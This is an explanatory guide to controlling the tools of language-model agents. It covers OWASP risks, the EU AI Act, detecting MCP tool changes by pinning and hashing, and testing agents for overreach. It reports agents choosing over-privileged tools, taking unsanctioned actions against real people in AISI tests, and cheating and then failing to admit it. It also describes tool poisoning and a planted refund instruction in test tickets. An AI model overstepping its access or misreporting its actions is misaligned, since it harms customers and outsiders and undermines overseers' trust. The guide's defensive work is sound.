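Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which backs the project, says this was the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He thinks the two match most clearly on excessive agency. The ranking suggests that the problem is widespread but doesn't show how often a newly added tool caused an incident.

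OWASP also has a separate list of ten risks for agentic applications, including "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Identity and Privilege Abuse" (Giskard, 2025). The list introduces a principle of "least agency", which means granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks (TechRepublic, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*). This principle extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, by also limiting what the agent may do without asking.

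The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter. It recommends deploying an agent in phases that gradually increase its access and autonomy, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them or roll them back. Before adding a tool, reviewers would then need evidence that the agent had handled its existing access well. The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A shop that followed this literally might not let its agent read customer records, and would have even less reason to let it issue refunds.

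### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on substantial modification concern high-risk AI systems. One of the Act's two high-risk categories covers areas including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The duties for systems in this category were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

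High-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, and they need a new one after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Adding a tool may meet this definition, but doesn't always.

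Schnurr (2026) wrote *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one of the paper's cases, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate the changes. A provider can therefore reduce the need for later assessments by describing a broad range of uses and changes in the first one.

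Customer support for an online shop isn't among the areas on Arthur Cox's list, so adding fetch_url or issue_refund probably wouldn't trigger these rules. But using the agent to filter job applicants would be a high-risk use, and under Article 25 of the Act the shop could then take on the legal duties of a provider.

The rules fit agents poorly. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment to compare a change with. If a provider gives such a system tools and planning abilities, the system may start to contribute to high-risk purposes nobody deployed it for. He argues that Article 25 isn't well suited to purposes that emerge from the system's own behaviour.

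Schnurr also describes a legal version of the problem with approving tools one at a time. A hospital uses several AI systems, each assessed separately. The first scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, because a plan declared in advance covers it. But the other two systems now receive scores outside the range their makers tested. The combined system may have become riskier even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

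Official guidance may settle some of this. In June 2026 Schnurr reported that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. On 19 May the European Commission issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that these aren't binding but will probably become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act.

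### The complaint about delay

Teams may object that a central review delays their work and drives people to unapproved tools. An employee who has to wait three weeks for a calendar connection may instead link her work calendar to a personal account with another agent. The company then has the same risk, but without an entry in the inventory. OpenAI also warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users "toward less governed alternatives".

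Sorting requests into light and full review removes much of the delay, since most of a light review can run automatically. The company can also offer staff tools good enough that they don't need to look elsewhere. In the interview with Help Net Security, Scott says Immuta reviews agents and has also built a workspace where employees create their own within limits the company manages. Immuta also trains all its employees, because they are often the first to notice when their agent behaves badly.

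A list of pre-approved tools would speed up the review further, but a program would still have to recompute the closure for each agent, because individually approved tools can form a forbidden combination.

When a team is in a hurry, granting access for a fixed time is often the best compromise. If the access expires after two weeks, the team can start at once on test data or with a few trusted users, and the reviewer has those two weeks to finish the review. If she hasn't finished by then, the access stops.

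Neither OpenAI nor Scott gives figures on how long reviews take or how many people avoid them, so the size of the problem is unknown. The complaint is a convincing argument against putting every request in the same queue, but a much weaker one against fully reviewing tools like fetch_url, where a short delay could prevent an irreversible disclosure.

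## Detecting changes made by tool providers

The shop's agent has no dangerous combinations at the end of month 8, because lookup_customer has been narrowed and fetch_url replaced. In month 10, the payment provider's update adds issue_refund without any request to the reviewer. To catch changes like this, she needs a record of what she approved and a program that compares it with what the provider offers now.

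### How an approved tool changes

Many MCP servers are packages that run on the user's machine. If the agent's settings name a package without a version number, the machine may download the newest release each time the agent starts. The package's developer can therefore change the agent by publishing a new release.

Other servers run on the provider's machines, where the provider can edit the code at any time. The shop's payment server works this way, so the provider could remove the limit on payment_status while the agent's settings stay the same.

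A provider can also add a tool to a server the agent already uses, which is how the agent gets issue_refund. If the client gives the model every tool the server lists, the model can call the new one immediately.

A provider can also change a server's address while keeping its name. Developers often find servers through the official MCP registry, a public directory that links each server's name to its packages or web address. If the provider replaces the address there, an agent that later looks up the name connects to a different machine.

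### How a client learns of a new tool list

Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a client gets notices of changes to a server's tool list only if it subscribes to them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server acknowledges the subscription and sends a notice when the list changes, and the client then requests the list again. No step in this sequence requires a person to approve the new list, though a client's developers can add an approval step.

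The previous version of the Model Context Protocol recommended that applications show users which tools the model can see and ask them to confirm operations (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A user who confirms a refund this way approves one call without reviewing whether the agent should have a refund tool.

The notices are also an unreliable way to detect changes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Notification Subscriptions*, a guide for Ruby programmers, a server honours a subscription only for the kinds of notice it has declared, so a server that declares none can change its tools without sending any. Some clients have also ignored the notices they received, as users of the coding program Cursor complained in the forum thread *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*.

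Servers now also attach a lifetime to each tool list, so a client can keep a saved copy instead of fetching the list repeatedly. Under the Model Context Protocol, the lifetime is meant to supplement the notices. A client that relies on the saved copy alone may not detect a new tool until the lifetime runs out. If the provider changes only a tool's code, the list stays the same, so the server has no list change to announce.

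### How often servers change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the entire official registry in August 2026. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared consecutive versions of these on the three things the registry tracks: a short description, the packages to install, and the addresses of remote servers. At least one of the three had changed for 51.1% of the servers, and 40.6% had a "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination differed.

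Many silent changes are probably trivial. A rewritten description, which 36.4% of the servers had, counts as a silent change even if the developer only corrected a spelling mistake. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

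None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition (the name, description and input schema that the client gives the model), because the registry's format has no place for one. Someone who watched the registry all year would therefore not have seen a payment server add a refund tool.

Kraishan also looked for tool poisoning, in which a provider hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. A scan for known patterns in the source code of 14,353 servers found no cases. However, Kraishan recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, and the scan couldn't recognise disguised instructions. The result is good evidence that crude poisoning is rare in the registry, but weak evidence about subtler attacks.

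In the same scan, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance explains both. Kraishan also checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 165 were real. A silent change is a reason to look at a server more closely, but it doesn't show that the server is unsafe.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 saved copies that cover 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the servers present at the start had a change in their registry entry. Across three separate 30-day periods, the figure ranged from 11.4% to 12.3%. Three-quarters of the servers had no changes to their entries, and the 5% with the most changes accounted for 61% of the total.

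Extrapolating from the daily rate of change overestimates how many servers change in a month, because the same servers keep changing. On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If these changes were spread randomly across servers, 35.8% of servers would have changed within 30 days, three times what Bharti measured.

Kraishan's and Bharti's rates of change are similar when Kraishan's is calculated over the whole registry. Kraishan's finding that 51.1% of servers changed leaves out servers with only one version, which had no later version to compare. The 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry, close to the quarter that changed in Bharti's data. The remaining differences have opposite effects on the comparison. Kraishan's records go back eleven months, which gives servers more time to change and would raise Kraishan's rate, while Bharti counted a change to any field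 of the entry instead of just three, which would raise Bharti's.

Neither figure covers the tools. Both studies track a description of the whole server, which is at most 100 characters long, and Bharti found that it changed for only 3.3% of servers within 30 days.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how tools change, comparing 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. The average number of tools rose from version to version, as did the number of inputs and the length of the descriptions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools each server started with and deprecated another 22.1%. The main changes were new tools and rewritten descriptions.

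These servers averaged 18 versions each, compared with about three for the registry as a whole, so they were probably developed more actively than most. The percentages compare each server's first version with its latest, regardless of the time between them, so they can't be converted into a monthly rate. Still, the rising tool counts suggest that it is ordinary for a server to gain a tool, as the shop's payment server does.

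### Pinning and comparing

Pinning means recording a tool's exact version or content at approval and refusing anything that differs. A team can build it up in five steps.

1. Pin the version of every package and the host of every remote server.
2. Compute a hash of each tool's full definition.
3. Compare the hashes each time the agent connects.
4. Hold back any new or changed tool until someone has reviewed it.
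5. Sweep every server on a fixed schedule.

For a package, the agent's settings should give the exact version number and a digest, which is a fingerprint of the package's files. The digest lets the machine refuse the package if someone replaces the files but keeps the version number. The team should also specify exact versions of the libraries the package uses, because a fresh installation may otherwise bring in newer ones. Kraishan recommends that clients record package digests and hosts at first use and alert the user if either changes. Recording them at approval is safer, because a harmful change could come before the first use.

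A hash is a short string that a program computes from text, and it will almost certainly change if anyone edits the text. The hash should cover the tool's name, description, input schema and labels. If it left out the schema, the team would miss a change such as the new recipient field in the earlier export_report example.

The program has to prepare the text the same way every time before hashing it. When Bharti compared descriptions from the registry with hashes a scanner had stored earlier, 781 didn't match. In 34 of those cases, the only difference was that the scanner had removed extra spaces before hashing.

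The client must compare the hashes of new tool definitions with the approved hashes before the definitions reach the model, because a description can contain an injected instruction. It should repeat the comparison whenever it fetches the tool list again, since an agent that runs for weeks may rarely restart. The client also needs a separate set of approved hashes for each account the agent runs under.

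If a tool's hash isn't on the approved list, the client leaves that tool out of the model's input and alerts the reviewer, while the agent keeps its other tools. Since July 2026, each Model Context Protocol request to a remote server has also carried the tool's name in a header. This lets a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and the server, allow or refuse calls without reading their contents. A gateway with the approved list can therefore stop a call to an unreviewed tool that the client has let through.

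### The refund tool in month 10

When the reviewer approves payment_status in month 8, she records the server's host and version and the tool's hash. In month 10, the client's comparison looks like this.

| Item | Approved in month 8 | Found in month 10 | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The provider's payment host | The same | Connects |
| Server version | 3.2 | 3.3 | Alerts the reviewer |
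| payment_status | Hash 7c1e… | Hash 7c1e… | Offers the tool to the model |
| issue_refund | Not on the list | Hash b40a… | Holds the tool back and alerts the reviewer |

The shop can't refuse version 3.3, because the server runs on the provider's machines. But the agent never sees issue_refund, so text in a customer's ticket can't make the agent pay out money. The support team keeps using payment_status while the reviewer gives the refund tool a full review and finds that it would complete a forbidden combination with read_ticket.

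Pinning doesn't limit what the payment key can do, so any other program that holds the key can still call issue_refund until finance replaces it with a read-only key.

The hash for payment_status matches, so its definition hasn't changed. The provider may still have changed the code behind it, so the reviewer repeats her month 8 test with the two test customers.

### Sweeping every server

A sweep compares every server with its approved record, whether or not anyone has received notice of a change. It finds changes on servers that agents rarely use. The reviewer can check the scopes of the keys at the same time. The program should fetch a fresh tool list from each server rather than rely on a saved copy. In Bharti's scan of registry descriptions, 747 of the 18,543 current verdicts applied to text that the registry no longer published. About half of those were out of date from the start because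 the scanner had read an old copy.

Re-checking only servers selected for their past changes can miss most of those that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and selected the top 5%. This selection included only about 20% of the already-known servers whose descriptions changed in the following weeks.

Past changes predict later ones, but few servers have changed before. Among servers that Bharti could follow through both halves of the 89 days, 13.8% of those that changed a description in the first half also changed one in the second, compared with 2.8% of the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 servers have changed their descriptions before. At these rates, about 7 of those 50 and about 27 of the other 950 will change a description later. Someone who checks only the 50 will find 7 of the 34 servers that change, or about a fifth.

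Checking more of the ranked servers doesn't help much, because the ranking can't distinguish between servers that have never changed. It also misses every server that joins the registry after the ranking is made. About half of the servers whose descriptions changed had joined later, so checking the top 5% caught only about 10% of all the servers with changed descriptions.

Bharti recommends re-checking a description as soon as its hash changes, and re-checking all descriptions at regular intervals. For a registry of 19,000 servers, a weekly check of all of them means about 2,700 checks a day. A company with 20 servers can use a program to compare all their hashes each week in minutes, so it gains nothing by leaving any out.

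### Behaviour that changes under the same version

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools with pinned versions keep giving the same answers. They recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, then sent the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

None of the changes looked malicious. Three weather tools returned updated content. A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation gave completely different answers by day 55, although its recorded version hadn't changed. The other three tools changed when the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same versions, because the servers depended on an unpinned library whose newer release worded error messages differently. The sample is small and includes only tools that read data, so it can't be used to estimate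 how often tools in general change. But it shows that neither a pinned version nor a matching definition guarantees the same behaviour.

Chen and colleagues built a gate to catch such changes. When a team approves a tool, the gate generates up to 512 test requests from the tool's input schema and stores the responses. Later it resends a random sample of these requests. It removes fields that always vary, such as timestamps, and scores each new response from 0 to 1 by how much it differs from the stored one. If the average score exceeds a threshold, the gate blocks the tool. The sample has to stay secret because a dishonest provider who knew it could answer only those requests correctly.

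If a provider changes the responses to a fraction φ of inputs, m random tests include at least one affected input with probability 1 − (1 − φ)^m. For a change that affects 5% of inputs, 32 tests give 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. But one changed response among many may not raise the average above the threshold. In a further trial, altered tools that gave different answers to one input in twenty passed the gate in 14 of 22 cases, even when the gate used every stored test. With stricter thresholds, the gate caught smaller changes but also blocked every legitimate update in the trial that changed a tool's answers.

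The researchers then tested the gate on an agent given 16 tasks. They replaced some of its tools with altered versions that kept the original descriptions but returned wrong values. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks without the gate and in 9 with it. The gate blocked 102 calls.

All the remaining wrong values came from two tools. One stored data between calls, and its tests requested data that had never been created. The other accepted so few kinds of input that the gate could generate only seven different tests. No test of either tool reached the altered behaviour, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The agent received the maximum score for task success with and without the gate, so a team that monitored only completed tasks would have missed the wrong values.

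The gate compares only responses, so it would pass a tool that returned the usual answer while secretly sending a copy of the data elsewhere. Every test runs the tool, and Chen and colleagues warn that tests must be limited to read-only tools or a sandbox. That rules out testing issue_refund on the shop's live system.

### How much work to expect

Suppose a company uses 20 MCP servers and each has an 11.9% chance of changing in a given month, the rate Bharti measured for registry entries. An average of 20 × 0.119, or about 2.4, servers would change each month. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − 0.881²⁰, or about 92%. With the review times from the earlier example, reviewing 2.4 changes would take about 36 minutes a month if all got a light review and nearly ten hours if all got a full one.

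A real company's figures could be quite different. Bharti's rate covers changes to registry entries, and a provider can publish a new version without changing any tool, or change a tool without updating the entry. The rate also counts each server only once, so a server that changes often could trigger several reviews in a month. If the company's tools change only as often as the registry's short descriptions do, it should expect about 0.7 changes a month and a 49% chance of at least one.

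Newer servers also change more often. Among servers that Bharti followed for at least ten weeks, the rate fell from about 20 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to about 7 in the tenth. A company that has just connected 20 newly published servers should therefore expect more changes to review than a company whose 20 servers have been public for a year.

Changes are probably not independent either. One provider may update several servers on the same day, and a new version of MCP may lead many developers to publish updates at once. Such clustering doesn't affect the average of 2.4, but it makes months with no changes and months with many changes more common. The company can get a better estimate by recording hashes for two or three months before deciding how much time to set aside.

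### Pinning and security fixes

Pinning also delays fixes. Suppose a package has a flaw that lets strangers read customers' orders, and its developer fixes the flaw in the next release. A company that has pinned the old version keeps the flaw until someone approves the new release. Without a pin, the company would get the fix at the next restart, but it would get a malicious release just as quickly.

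Old versions can also stop working. Liu and colleagues had hoped to test agents on past releases of real servers, but many failed because of broken dependencies. A team that pins a version for a year may then have to accept a year's changes in one rushed update.

Well-meant updates can also disrupt an agent. Liu and colleagues had a language model make five rounds of realistic changes to 123 servers. GPT-5.4's average task score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding a tool did more damage than any other kind of change. A team that tests updates before accepting them therefore avoids some ordinary failures as well as attacks.

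The conflict is smaller for remote servers. The provider installs fixes on its own machines, and the client withholds a tool from the agent only if the tool's definition is new or changed. The shop got every fix in version 3.3 on the day of its release, even though issue_refund was on hold.

Whether to pin a package or let it update automatically depends on how fast the team can review an update. A team that takes three months leaves known flaws open for that long, and may be safer with automatic updates from a provider it trusts. A team that can review security releases within a day or two loses little by pinning. A program can do most of that review by checking whether the tool definitions, hosts and required permissions have changed. Every pin should have an expiry date, after which the team must approve a newer version or stop using the package.

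None of these researchers measured how often pinning delays a fix or how often it blocks a harmful release, so teams have to judge by what each tool can do. A bad release of a tool that moves money or handles private data could do irreversible harm, which justifies pinning the tool and reviewing new releases quickly. A currency converter that returns only numbers and runs in a sandbox can update itself, as long as the client still checks its definition and holds back anything new.

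## Testing whether the agent uses its wider reach

In month 10 the shop's refund tool is on hold, and the support team wants it released. The reviewer knows from the closure that an agent with read_ticket and issue_refund could pay out money because of instructions in a ticket. To find out how likely that is, she has to give the agent test tickets and count how often it uses the refund tool.

### What the agent could do and what it tends to do

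The closure shows what the agent could do, while a behavioural test measures how often one model uses an ability in the situations the tester tried.

A single bad run proves that the agent can do something harmful, but a clean test only shows how it behaves under the conditions tested. If the agent doesn't call issue_refund on 100 ordinary tickets, the reviewer knows only how this model handles tickets like those while every tool is working. She doesn't know what the agent does when payment_status is down, or after she switches to another model. A low rate of harmful actions on ordinary tickets also doesn't limit what a determined attacker can achieve. In the GitLost demonstration, the researchers reworded their request until the guardrails failed.

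### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents pick powerful tools they don't need. The study uses 544 simulated scenarios, each with a user's request and six tools. In one, the agent has to enrol a student in a biology course. Three tools do this through the college's normal procedures, and three use much more authority, for example by writing directly to the database. Two language models and human reviewers checked that any of the six tools could complete the task alone in every scenario, so the agent never needs a powerful one.

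The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", but a second call to the same tool works. The powerful tools work immediately. The agent has five turns. The over-privileged tool use rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried every ordinary tool.

Among eleven models, the rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, and six models exceeded 30%. Most models were especially likely to choose tools that used administrator rights or skipped safety checks, and less likely to choose tools that affected more people or records than the request required.

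Agents turned to powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Fewer runs reached the later stages, so the chance of switching rose even faster than these counts.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the same scenarios on eight models. When every tool worked, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios. With the errors, it used one too early in 56.6%.

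The original rate doesn't count an agent as over-privileged if it tries each ordinary tool once before turning to a powerful one, even though a second try of any ordinary tool would have worked. When the researchers counted every use of a powerful tool, the rate for Kimi K2.5 rose from 18.0% to 87.3%.

| Model | Powerful tool used too early, June 2026 | Powerful tool used too early, October 2026 rerun | Any use of a powerful tool, October 2026 rerun |
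|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
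| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

The June figures for GLM-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and MiniMax-M2.7 are totals calculated from the paper's results for each subject area.

The two sets of results mostly agree on which models overreach more, but Llama's rate fell from 55.9% to 12.9%. In the rerun, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The studies also differed in the order of the tools and the software serving the models. A team therefore can't assume a published rate applies to its own setup, even if it uses the same model.

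### Overreach with skills

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) tests for the same tendency in agents that use skills. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management. It sorts 60 skills and 174 tools into five levels of privilege, from viewing basic information to bulk administration, but the models don't see these levels.

The first task, with 600 requests, tests which skill the model chooses. The model reads a request and short descriptions of 20 skills, and should pick the least privileged skill that can handle the request. The second task, with 1,543 requests, tests which tools the model chooses. The model gets the right skill, the full document explaining the skill's limits, and a list of every tool in that area, including tools beyond those limits.

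| Model | Choosing a skill: failed | Choosing a skill: overreached | Choosing tools: failed | Choosing tools: overreached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 30.5% | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 52.7% | 66.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.5% | 45.5% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 40.3% | 56.8% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5% | 35.5% | 47.4% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 41.2% | 41.2% | 49.2% | 47.8% |
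| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 43.7% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 38.5% | 38.5% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.8% | 39.2% | 53.7% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 44.5% | 53.0% | 48.6% |

The failure rates include empty and unreadable answers, which aren't overreach. This affects one of the paper's main claims, that OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 is less safe than GPT-5.4-mini. When choosing tools, GPT-5.4 overreached less than the smaller model, and its failure rate was higher only because it gave no usable answer to 22.8% of requests.

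Models failed to choose the right skill in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when the request made the required authority fairly clear, but in 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording suggested a broader job than the user needed.

The researchers describe three mistaken justifications for choosing a broader tool:

- **It is more convenient.** Asked for a count of unread emails, a model called a tool that summarises the whole mailbox and needs no inputs. The narrower tool needed the names of the folder and account.
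- **The request has several parts.** Asked to search two folders, GPT-5.4 used a tool that searches every folder and account, when it could have searched the two folders one at a time.
- **The narrower tool lacks an optional feature.** Asked to send an email marked "high priority", a model switched to a more privileged sending tool because the permitted one had no priority setting.

These are the researchers' interpretations, because the models had to answer with tool calls alone and couldn't give reasons. The models also couldn't ask the user whether the priority flag mattered, which a deployed agent might do.

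The overreach rates for choosing tools are probably too high, because the researchers counted any tool outside the expected set as overreach, even if it had no more privilege than the expected ones. In online shopping, no model matched the expected set on more than 2.2% of requests, compared with 29.6% to 55.0% for email, which suggests that some of the expected sets were too strict. Two of the researchers checked 200 requests from both tasks and initially agreed on 193, so the answers aren't arbitrary. The results for choosing a skill are more reliable because they depend on the skill's level.

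Both benchmarks use simulated tools, and neither includes attackers. None of the three papers tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

### Testing an addition

The reviewer tests issue_refund in an isolated copy of the shop's system, with invented customers and a fake payment service, because testing with live connections can harm outsiders. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise against a simulated network 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The agents had live internet access, and OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told them how they could use it.

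She then runs five steps.

1. **Rerun the old tasks with the new tool present.** She takes past tickets that didn't need a refund and runs each with and without issue_refund. The agent shouldn't call the tool, and its answers shouldn't get worse.
2. **Add tasks where a narrower tool suffices.** A customer writes that she may have been charged twice. The agent can check with payment_status and has no reason to refund anything until it has done so.
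3. **Make the narrower tool fail.** In some runs payment_status returns one temporary error and then works. In others it keeps failing. The agent should try again, then pass the ticket to staff. It shouldn't refund the customer just to close the complaint.
4. **Plant harmless outside instructions.** Some tickets end with a line telling the agent to refund one penny on a test order. She varies the wording and position, and runs the same tickets without the line for comparison.
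5. **Measure unneeded use of the wider tool.** She counts the runs in which the agent calls issue_refund first, before trying payment_status, or at any point when the ticket didn't justify it.

The justifications in FORTIS suggest more tickets for the second step, such as one where a customer asks about three orders at once or wants a detail that payment_status doesn't show.

To count how often the agent uses its wider reach, the reviewer checks the log of tool calls, since the agent's own account may be wrong. In AISI's cyber evaluations, cheating meant an out-of-scope or prohibited action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

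She also records whether the agent finished the job, because an agent that does nothing never misuses a tool. Parkinson and colleagues found that labelling each tool with its level of privilege cut Llama's use of powerful tools from 12.9% to 3.9%, but also cut its task completion from 82.0% to 45.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of tasks without extra instructions, mostly because it stopped and reported the errors. At the shop, stopping to report an error would be a good result if payment_status stays down, but a poor one if a second try would have worked.

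### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent misuses the refund tool in a fraction p of runs. The chance of seeing no misuse in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence, the reviewer sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 runs, p is 0.0295, or about 3%. If the shop gets 2,000 similar tickets a month, a clean test of 100 runs is still compatible with about 60 unneeded refunds a month. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of p. Lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of the 100 runs produces an unneeded refund, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

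Small tests easily miss fairly common behaviour. AISI's agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of runs. At that rate, a test of only ten runs would have a better than 40% chance of showing no unsanctioned action.

The formula assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one ticket tend to give similar results. Suppose the reviewer writes 20 tickets and runs each five times. If results for the same ticket have a correlation of 0.5, her 100 runs carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the limit is nearly 9%. She would learn more from running 100 different tickets once each. Some repetition is still useful, because a model can succeed on one attempt at a ticket and fail on the next. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks, found high variation between runs.

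She should calculate a separate limit for each kind of test, since 80 clean runs with working tools provide little evidence about how the agent behaves when payment_status fails, as it did in 20 runs. Each limit also applies only to tickets like the ones she tested.

### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the model tested, so the reviewer has to repeat all the tests when the team switches models, even if nobody has added a tool.

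Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack, provide good evidence that stronger models get further with the same tools. *RangeFactory* (2026) gave four models the same prompt and attack tools, with up to 300 turns and one hour per run, and their success rates differed substantially. One of the models, GPT-5.6-Luna, succeeded in 4.5% of runs when given the least information and 23.5% when told the target services and their known flaws. More information can therefore extend what an agent achieves, much as a new tool can.

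A model can also improve from one version to the next. AISI built a 32-step range that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. AISI also reported that the newer version solved a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce an improvement as large as the one on the first range nearly one time in five, so the result on the second range is more convincing evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a larger jump on a test of attacks against real software, where success on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra.

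These are all hacking tasks, and AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders. The results don't predict how a customer support agent will behave, but they show that a model's failure to complete a long chain of steps is a poor long-term safeguard.

A new model may also be more restrained in some ways but less in others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as much more robust to prompt injection than Sol and less likely to make unauthorised transactions or take excessive access. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security vendor Socket, reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, though Astra got more flags for searching for credentials. In separate simulations, AISI found that Astra attempted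 unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

FORTIS reports similarly mixed results. Gemini 3.1-Pro overreached less than Gemini 3 Flash when choosing tools, but its failure rate on the plainest requests was 22.5%, compared with 4.5% for Flash. The shop therefore can't tell from a better average whether the new model will be more careful with refunds.

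### Training the model or removing the tool

A team that relies on a well-trained model can keep one agent for many kinds of work, including tasks that need the wider tool, and doesn't have to predict every case. Training can also reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded it for completing tasks with ordinary tools. Its rate of over-privileged use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

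General safety training is no substitute. When Yang and colleagues trained two other models to refuse harmful requests, one improved slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other got worse, from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to enrol a student is harmless, so training a model only to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to avoid the database tool.

Instructing an agent takes less work than training it. When Parkinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to follow least privilege, its use of powerful tools at any point fell from 16.0% to 4.8%. Adding privilege labels lowered it to 2.4%. For Kimi K2.5, the instruction and labels together reduced the rate from 87.3% to 57.0%, which is still far too high for a tool that moves money. On most models, labels alone mainly made the agent try ordinary tools first and turn to a powerful one later.

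If the team removes the wider tool, the agent can't call it, however the ticket is worded and however the model is trained or upgraded. The team still has to check that no other tool gives the agent the same ability. Removal wouldn't stop the agent from completing any task in Yang and colleagues' scenarios, because the ordinary tools always suffice. Some real tasks do need more powerful tools, and none of these studies measured how much useful work a team loses by removing them.

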